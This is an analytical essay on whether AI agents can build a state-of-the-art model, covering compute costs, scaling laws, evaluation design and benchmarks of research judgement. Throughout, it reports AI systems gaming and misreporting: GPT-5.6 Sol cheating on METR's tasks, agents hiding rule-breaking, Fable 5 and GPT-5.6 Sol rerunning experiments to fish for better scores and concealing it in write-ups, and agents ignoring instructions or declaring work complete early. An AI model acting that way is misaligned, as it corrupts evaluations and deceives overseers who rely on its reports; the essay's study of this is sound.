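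In October, Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the company's account. One researcher built the model in three and a half months, with agents producing more than 99% of the code and helping with experiments and troubleshooting. Computing for the research, small trials and final training run cost less than $10 million. The researcher chose which approaches to pursue and judged the results.

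If the account is accurate, agents have greatly reduced the labour needed to build a foundation model. Olmo 3 had 67 authors, and its $2.75 million cost did not include the research. But "one researcher" may not count everyone who contributed, such as colleagues who prepared data or maintained the hardware. The researcher also still decided what to try and what counted as success. No agent in Singularity-Bench had to make those decisions at this scale or cost.

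The company measured how well the model predicts code from seven repositories published after its training. Mirendil-Base scored 0.222 bits per byte, where lower is better. Kimi K3 scored 0.193, GLM-5.3 0.242, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base 0.243 and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B-Base 0.247. DeepSeek and Nemotron are the fairest comparisons because they are also base models. Mirendil-Base had about 10% lower error than either. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were post-trained, which often makes a model worse at predicting raw text, but Kimi K3 still did clearly better than Mirendil-Base.

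Mirendil-Base did not beat the best model of any kind, even on the company's own measure. The scores also don't establish how it ranks among models of its size or how well it handles anything other than code. Predicting code is a different skill from writing working programs, and EconoTimes points out that the company reported no independent test of coding.

Mirendil had commercial reasons to present the model favourably. Less than three weeks after the EconoTimes report, it announced that it had raised $1 billion, as Sophia Chen writes in *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A*. But the company does not claim to have removed people from the process, and it said it had not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. When it announced Mirendil-Base, post-training had only begun, and two larger models were about 80% and 19% of the way through training.

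## Beating the state of the art

The last clause of the test is the hardest to satisfy if "state of the art" means the best model of any kind. No published test has let an agent work alone at near the scale of a leading model. The leading model also changes every few weeks, and any claim to have beaten it would need proof that the scores were genuine.

### What a leading run costs

When Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at pretraining in Singularity-Bench, it used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The non-profit Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four million times as much as Opus 5.5's run, and that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 2,600 times as much.

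Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. Larger runs have probably taken place. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are becoming common. The first known one was for Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

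All these figures are rough because developers often keep their training compute secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out. For example, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments by Anthropic that suggested a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine.

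An H100 chip can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might sustain 40% of that in a large training run. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take roughly 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $700 million, not far from the $500 million that Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives for Grok 4.

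The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100s would need about 160 megawatts.

The final training run is only part of the cost. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI collected. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which covers both experiments and final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry commentary, describes developing a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar project.

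### Winning with less compute

A larger training run does not guarantee a better model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI lists this score beside estimates of training compute, and marks the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
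| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training far more productive, so developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training might now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are illustrative, and the true saving differs between benchmarks.

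OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than the company had while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

So an agent with a better method could beat a rival with more resources, but it might need a large budget to get the method working. Models trained with little compute have also tended to match earlier leaders instead of current ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out nine months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth of the compute. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released the day before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 161.3, more than 11 points above it. DeepSeek's run also used about 80,000 times as much compute as Opus 5.5's run.

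### Predicting a large run from small ones

To extrapolate from small trial models to a large one, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of runs of different sizes. A simple version is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

L is the prediction error of a model trained with compute C. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates E, A and b from the small runs, then uses them to predict the error of the planned run.

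Suppose b is 0.15, a plausible value for language models. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 29% of the avoidable error, and going from Opus 5.5's budget to Grok 4's would leave about 10% of that error. But if b is really 0.14, about 12% would remain, and the builder would need three times as much compute to reach the promised 10%. At Grok 4's price, the additional compute would cost a billion dollars.

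A sensible developer would not extrapolate that far in one step. Ten trial runs at a hundredth of the final size together cost a tenth as much as the final run, so the developer can correct its estimates as it scales up. An agent could do the same if someone paid for the trials.

These predictions can work well for moderate extrapolations. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted the relation between compute and benchmark scores across eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow then used the fit to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or better.

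OpenAI may still have been disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. A scaling law predicts only how one recipe improves with size, so a builder can match its own forecast exactly and still fail the test because a competitor has found a better recipe.

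Small runs also give little warning of engineering problems. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5* that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several at once. He says the next tenfold increase will require fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when parts fail.

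Simple arithmetic explains his concern. Suppose a chip and the equipment around it fail once every 50,000 hours on average, or nearly six years. Opus 5.5 had four chips for 12 hours, so the chance of a failure was about one in a thousand. On 100,000 chips, something would fail about every half-hour for five months. The builder has to save its progress often, replace the failed parts and restart without corrupting the model. When the training error suddenly jumps, it also has to decide whether to wait for it to recover or go back to an earlier copy and lose days of work.

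An agent would also get very few attempts. At $500 million per attempt, the roughly 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried would cost $350 billion. OpenAI's research-compute budget for 2025 would have covered about 18 attempts, with nothing left for experiments. The agents described so far succeeded largely by trying many things and keeping what worked. On the final run they would have to be right almost the first time, a different skill that cheap trials measure poorly.

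### A target that keeps moving

GPT-4 held the top score on the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A builder whose main run took five months could therefore expect the leader to change about three times before the run finished.

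The AI system would have to aim for the score that will be highest on the day its model is released. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. At that pace, the target rises by about six points in five months. In late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and that Gemini Neon had also come out.

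The turnover is somewhat exaggerated because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide, so the index doesn't show which is better. If only statistically significant changes counted, several leads would have lasted moderately longer.

Which model leads also depends on the measure. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra came first on the overall index and in mathematics, but that Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering. A new model could therefore beat Astra overall and still lose to Fable in software engineering, which many customers pay for.

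An agent that could use all published work would still start behind the leaders. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind. An agent that copied the best public recipe perfectly would therefore produce a model a few months out of date. Part of this gap comes from unpublished methods and part from compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how much comes from each. To close the gap, an agent would have to rediscover some of the unpublished methods or find others as good.

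### Proving that the scores are real

Test questions can get into the training data by accident. Copies of popular benchmarks are scattered across the web, a model that writes synthetic data may repeat questions it has seen, and the usual text-matching checks miss paraphrases. The only reliable protection is to use questions that nobody had published when the builder finished collecting its data.

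Picking the best of many versions also inflates a score. Suppose ten equally good models each answer 200 questions, and each gets half right on average. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 55% on average, and the best of a hundred about 59%. On new questions, either winner would again average 50%. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is a particular risk for agents that run hundreds of trials.

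Reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the intended task, is harder to correct for. In PostTrainBench, a model that read the agents' code caught the ones that broke the rules, but it might have missed agents that hid their cheating better. METR (2026) had the same problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

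METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
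| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each of the three treatments can bias the estimate. Counting cheating attempts as failures can underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR regards none of the figures as robust, but it judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

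The proposed test is more vulnerable to this problem because the agent builds the model being evaluated. The agent could overfit the model to the benchmarks, and the finished model could itself cheat during the evaluation. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might miss both.

### What a sound demonstration would need

Before the work begins, the organisers should publish the budget, the permitted tools and teacher models, the benchmarks and the models to beat. They should compare the finished model with the leading model at the start of the test and the leading model at the end. If it beats only the earlier one, the agent has built a model that would have led a few months before, which would still be a remarkable result.

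Outside evaluators should write the test questions after the builder has fixed its training data, keep the questions secret and accept only one final model. They also need access to that exact model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it could not properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer. A capability test on an earlier version would likewise leave the final model unchecked.

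The evaluators should be free to publish what they find. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of that review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A claim that an AI system built a leading model by itself would be so valuable that evaluators would need the training data, the code and the records of every run, including the failed ones.

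A single success could be luck, but repeating a $500 million run five times would cost $2.5 billion. It would be cheaper to have the agent build several models from scratch at a hundredth of the size, for about $5 million each, and then one large model. If the small models all beat those built by human teams with the same budget, a win at full size is much less likely to be a fluke.

Finally, the organisers should log the time and wording of every human intervention. A count, such as Prime Intellect's figure of about 100 for its speedrun experiments, is not enough. Readers need to see the messages to distinguish a request for a status report, which contributes little, from a decision to abandon a failing run, which might determine the outcome. The log should also cover less visible choices, such as which of several agents received more compute.

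### Lack of money or lack of ability

Someone could object that agents fail this clause because they have too few chips. Nobody has given an agent 100,000 chips, and a brilliant university group with four would fail too. The objection is correct about the results so far.

Compute is scarce, but someone could in principle lend an agent a large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The lender would have to believe that the agent was likely enough to succeed, or that the experiment was worth the money anyway.

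Money alone does not enable human organisations to build a leading model. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend billions on one and argues that three of them have achieved little with the money. It names Meta as one of the three and blames dysfunction and changes of leadership. If an agent failed with the same budget, lack of compute would not explain the failure. But Meta fell short despite employing many capable researchers, so the failure would not show that the agent was worse than a good human team.

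A shortage of compute may also matter less than the objection suggests. The United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China but leads by only about seven months, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek has still kept within months of the leaders, so using scarce compute well is part of the ability the test is meant to measure. However, an agent with a few chips and half a day faces a far more severe shortage than DeepSeek does.

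The fairest way to tell the two explanations apart is to give agents and human teams equal budgets at several sizes, say $10,000, $1 million and $100 million. If the agents keep up as the budget grows, the remaining obstacle is probably money. If they fall behind, they lack something that matters at scale. The evidence from small models is mixed. Karpathy's improvements still helped when the model's depth was doubled, but the data-selection programs in AutoData lost their advantage at 1.3 billion parameters. Neither these experiments nor any other cheap one can show how an agent would cope with a cluster in which something breaks every half-hour.

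## Choosing research questions and ideas

An agent with plenty of money and no engineering problems could still lose to the leading companies, because the best public training recipes are months behind theirs. To get ahead, the agent needs either an idea its rivals lack or better judgement about which known ideas deserve an expensive training run.

Judgement matters because most ideas fail. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes on nanochat, and about 20 helped. A builder that could run only 35 trials, chosen at random from the same list, would find about one useful change on average.

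For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They have been right so far, though agents do much better when a task has a clear score.

### Measuring judgement

Researchers often call this kind of judgement taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance, so it measures only how well a contestant designs and interprets experiments. The measure is a ratio:

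compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 chip-hours of experiments and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Its judgement saves as much time as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested judgement separately from coding. Human and AI contestants could only describe experiments and read reports on them, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. The eight tasks, which the team keeps secret, include choosing pretraining data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The team recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

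Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between the eight tasks. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have not risen any faster. The recent acceleration is therefore in how soon models reach a good result, which saves money but helps less when a builder has to beat a record.

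Models also interpret results less carefully than the experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human contestants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

All the tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the team hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts always had a score, and their results might also have fallen without one.

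### Predicting which experiments will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can avoid running it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. They measured each error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical training runs produce different scores. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two figures. It has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

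Access to records of past experiments seems to improve rankings of research ideas more than a stronger model does. Wang and colleagues at Amazon also had Opus 5 rank proposed changes to reinforcement learning, inference and other work. Across five set-ups, giving it records of earlier experiments from the same set-up raised the average correlation between its ranking and the true order from 0.51 to 0.77. When the team compared 13 language models on one of these set-ups, the worst model with records scored 0.64, slightly above the best model without them, which scored 0.62. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at low effort improved it to 0.89.

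So part of a senior researcher's apparent good taste may be memory of many past experiments, which an agent can acquire by reading. That would favour the big companies, which have years of unpublished records. Records are also hard to collect where they would be most valuable. For reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, each experiment took about 400 GPU-hours. Giving Opus 5 the records of 34 of the team's 149 experiments raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

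Better predictions led to somewhat better research. Wang and colleagues let an agent run 24 experiments on a small model, using a predictor to help choose them. The agent's best improvement was 15.8% larger when the predictor started with records from the same set-up, and 11.6% larger when the records came from other set-ups.

### Inventing a method

A good forecaster still needs good proposals to choose from. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people recently published. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the early answer is "No". Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in a summary with the same title.

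Epoch AI tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could match self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then calculated what share of SDPO's improvement over that method each model had achieved.

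On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the improvement, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI counted only the permitted part of the method and compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that the model already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also hid how little they had found. They repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Someone would have to check everything such an agent reports, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

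Lack of ideas explains only part of the failure, because three agents also had trouble making a known idea, SDPO, work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt SDPO without mentioning it and got the highest score of any agent, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. These agents would presumably have had the same trouble with a good idea of their own.

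The result covers one method and a few agents. The comparison is also unfair to the agents, because SDPO was selected after it had succeeded. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have found nothing either. A fairer baseline would be several such teams that also started without the answer.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas among the entries in their own benchmark. Fable 5 sorted 540 final entries by 18 models into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, changes to the structure of a known part, and entries with a new part. It found no new parts in these entries or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts produced none either. Of their entries, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a known part. The benchmark doesn't show that people are more inventive than the models. Combining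 known parts was probably the sensible strategy for anyone given 40 chip-hours and a clear score.

### Whole research projects

There is no score for choosing the right research question or for abandoning a bad one in time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to answer from scratch. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online.

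Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, describes the two projects. One agent had to design a precise way to control a chatbot's personality, and the other a fault detector for a type of neural network. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for chips.

The agents read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers without help. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". A separate run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

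Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong. In their essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they mostly blame the agents' poor judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

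The agents also had automated reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of running better experiments. When the automated reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, and one declared its project complete seven hours early.

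Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to the experts' level. It can therefore design decent experiments when someone else has set the problem and the score, but when it has to decide what would count as progress, it can produce a paper that experts reject. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some outside experts told *Nature* that a stricter harness would prevent some of the failures, and Huxiu notes that the team is still improving its set-up. A harness could easily stop an agent from finishing early, but it is less clear how it could help an agent decide which research direction to keep.

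An AI system got a better result in blind peer review. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, one received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper, so it passed only the first round of review.

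The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The developers had also picked the most promising papers from the system's output, and that selection is part of the judgement in question. The successful paper reported that a promising technique did not help neural networks learn. This finding can be useful, but a builder cannot use it to beat the state of the art.

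### A community of agents

The largest test of agents choosing their own questions ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing research papers. People at 35 laboratories supplied the computers, budgets and broad topics. The 936 agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, reviewed one another's work and wrote 936 studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results.

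Two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 of the studies and a matched set of human preprints without seeing the authors' names. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
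| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These ratings are weak evidence because AI systems gave them after reading only the text. In a separate check, the organisers tried 21 text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a simple test involving text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

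The agents' papers look less rigorous when someone runs the code. An editor turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. A builder that reasoned this way would discard useful ideas after one small, noisy trial.

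The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The organisers compared 125 agent studies on it with 166 papers accepted at major conferences. They found that 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agent studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem. The proposed solution beat the strongest baseline in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agent had built, but didn't solve it.

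This gap is much larger than the one in the novelty ratings, but conferences choose papers partly for novelty, while the agents published everything they finished. The organisers also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents had less reason to look for solutions. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the report has not been peer-reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

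### Ideas or trial and error

These results may mean that a lack of good ideas will remain the bottleneck, and that agents will keep producing competent but minor work however many experiments they run. It may also be that an agent can use trial and error to find ideas that a person would have reached through insight, provided it can run enough trials and each takes little compute.

Human research gives the second reading some support, since much of it is less inventive than its reputation suggests. Most of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Opus 5.5 beat the human pretraining baseline in Singularity-Bench mainly with known methods. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar success, in which Claude Fable 5 sped up a program that already trained a small image classifier in 1.98 seconds. Opus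 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve that program. Fable 5 also gamed the task, as the post's title indicates.

However, trial and error needs cheap experiments and a score that the agent cannot game, and a team building a leading model is short of both. Some ideas, such as training models to reason, also improve a model more than any amount of tuning could. An agent that only adjusted existing recipes might never have tried that. It could have copied the idea later, but its rivals would already have had months to improve on it.

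Running more agents may help less than expected, because they tend to search in the same places. In controlled trials on alphaXiv, agents that could see one another's scores concentrated on an early leading approach instead of exploring others. A person running a large search would need to make the agents explore different areas, for example by assigning them different directions, and would then be supplying some of the judgement.

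Trial and error already seems to be enough to pass the loosest version of the proposed test, which is to beat a human-built recipe on the same budget. To beat the best model of any kind, an agent would probably need a new idea or unusually good judgement about existing ones. People still supply much of both at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, describes humans as a core part of the company's research loop.

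This weakness may not last. In TasteVal, entries that changed the structure of a known part were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common since. The AI Scientist's papers also improved as its developers used newer models. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval, which could help show how much of the weakness comes from limited compute. If an agent comes much closer to the human method with more GPU-hours alone, trial and error can replace at least some insight. If extra compute makes little difference and only newer models improve, compute was not the main thing the earlier agents lacked.

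## How much model development agents do inside AI companies

Only a few companies have the money and chips to build a leading model, so their records of how much of the work agents do are the most direct evidence for the proposed test. Their agents work on real models and in messy software, where nobody has divided the work into tasks with clear scores. But each company uses its own method to measure its agents' work, and it also sells those agents.

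OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, while Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. These figures could differ widely even if the agents were identical. For example, if researchers handed over 30% of their tasks and the agents finished 46% of those, the agents would complete only about 14% of all the tasks.

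### Tasks that agents finish alone

In a report dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's own summary. The figures for technical questions and for environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Environments are the practice tasks and checking programs that a model needs for reinforcement learning.

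| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something looks wrong. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*, vice-president Aidan Clark said OpenAI had used earlier models to monitor the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. To launch a run, an agent has to get the code, data, settings and cluster to work together, and one wrong setting can waste the whole run.

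The 25% for inference code is lower than Singularity-Bench might suggest. Opus 5.5's inference engine easily beat the human baseline in that benchmark, but most other agents' engines failed, and each engine had to serve only one model and one kind of traffic. OpenAI's agents probably have to change a large system that other teams depend on, which is harder to do safely. The 29% for environments fits better with earlier results, since most of the training tasks that agents wrote in AutoDataBench had the wrong difficulty.

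### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI described its approach in an earlier post on 6 September. An AI agent classified delegated tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the earlier description is only a rough guide to the newer figures.

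Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a great deal. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 have no clear outcome, the success rate without the unclear cases is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Research tasks whose results are hard to assess are also likely to need the most judgement.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 52% of the time if researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and inference coding tasks. If researchers switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

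Agents probably improved, though. If these were the only two kinds of work and agents got no better at either, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to nearly 40% of tasks to raise the success rate from 25% to 46%. Monitoring increased during 2026, but researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which may have held the success rate down.

A success rate of 46% is useful to a researcher who can check the result and try again. A system that builds a model alone has to be more reliable, because it performs many tasks in a row and later ones depend on earlier ones. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which published a similar chart, he estimates nine minutes. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

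On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about four hours. Naam concludes that such benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can grade, which leaves out much of the messiness of a company's own software.

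Even with an 80% success rate per task, an agent that never caught its own mistakes would complete ten tasks in a row only 11% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents catch some of their mistakes. At OpenAI, however, people often catch them. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

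### The automated research intern

In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Chief executive Sam Altman had set the September deadline in October 2025, along with a target of March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

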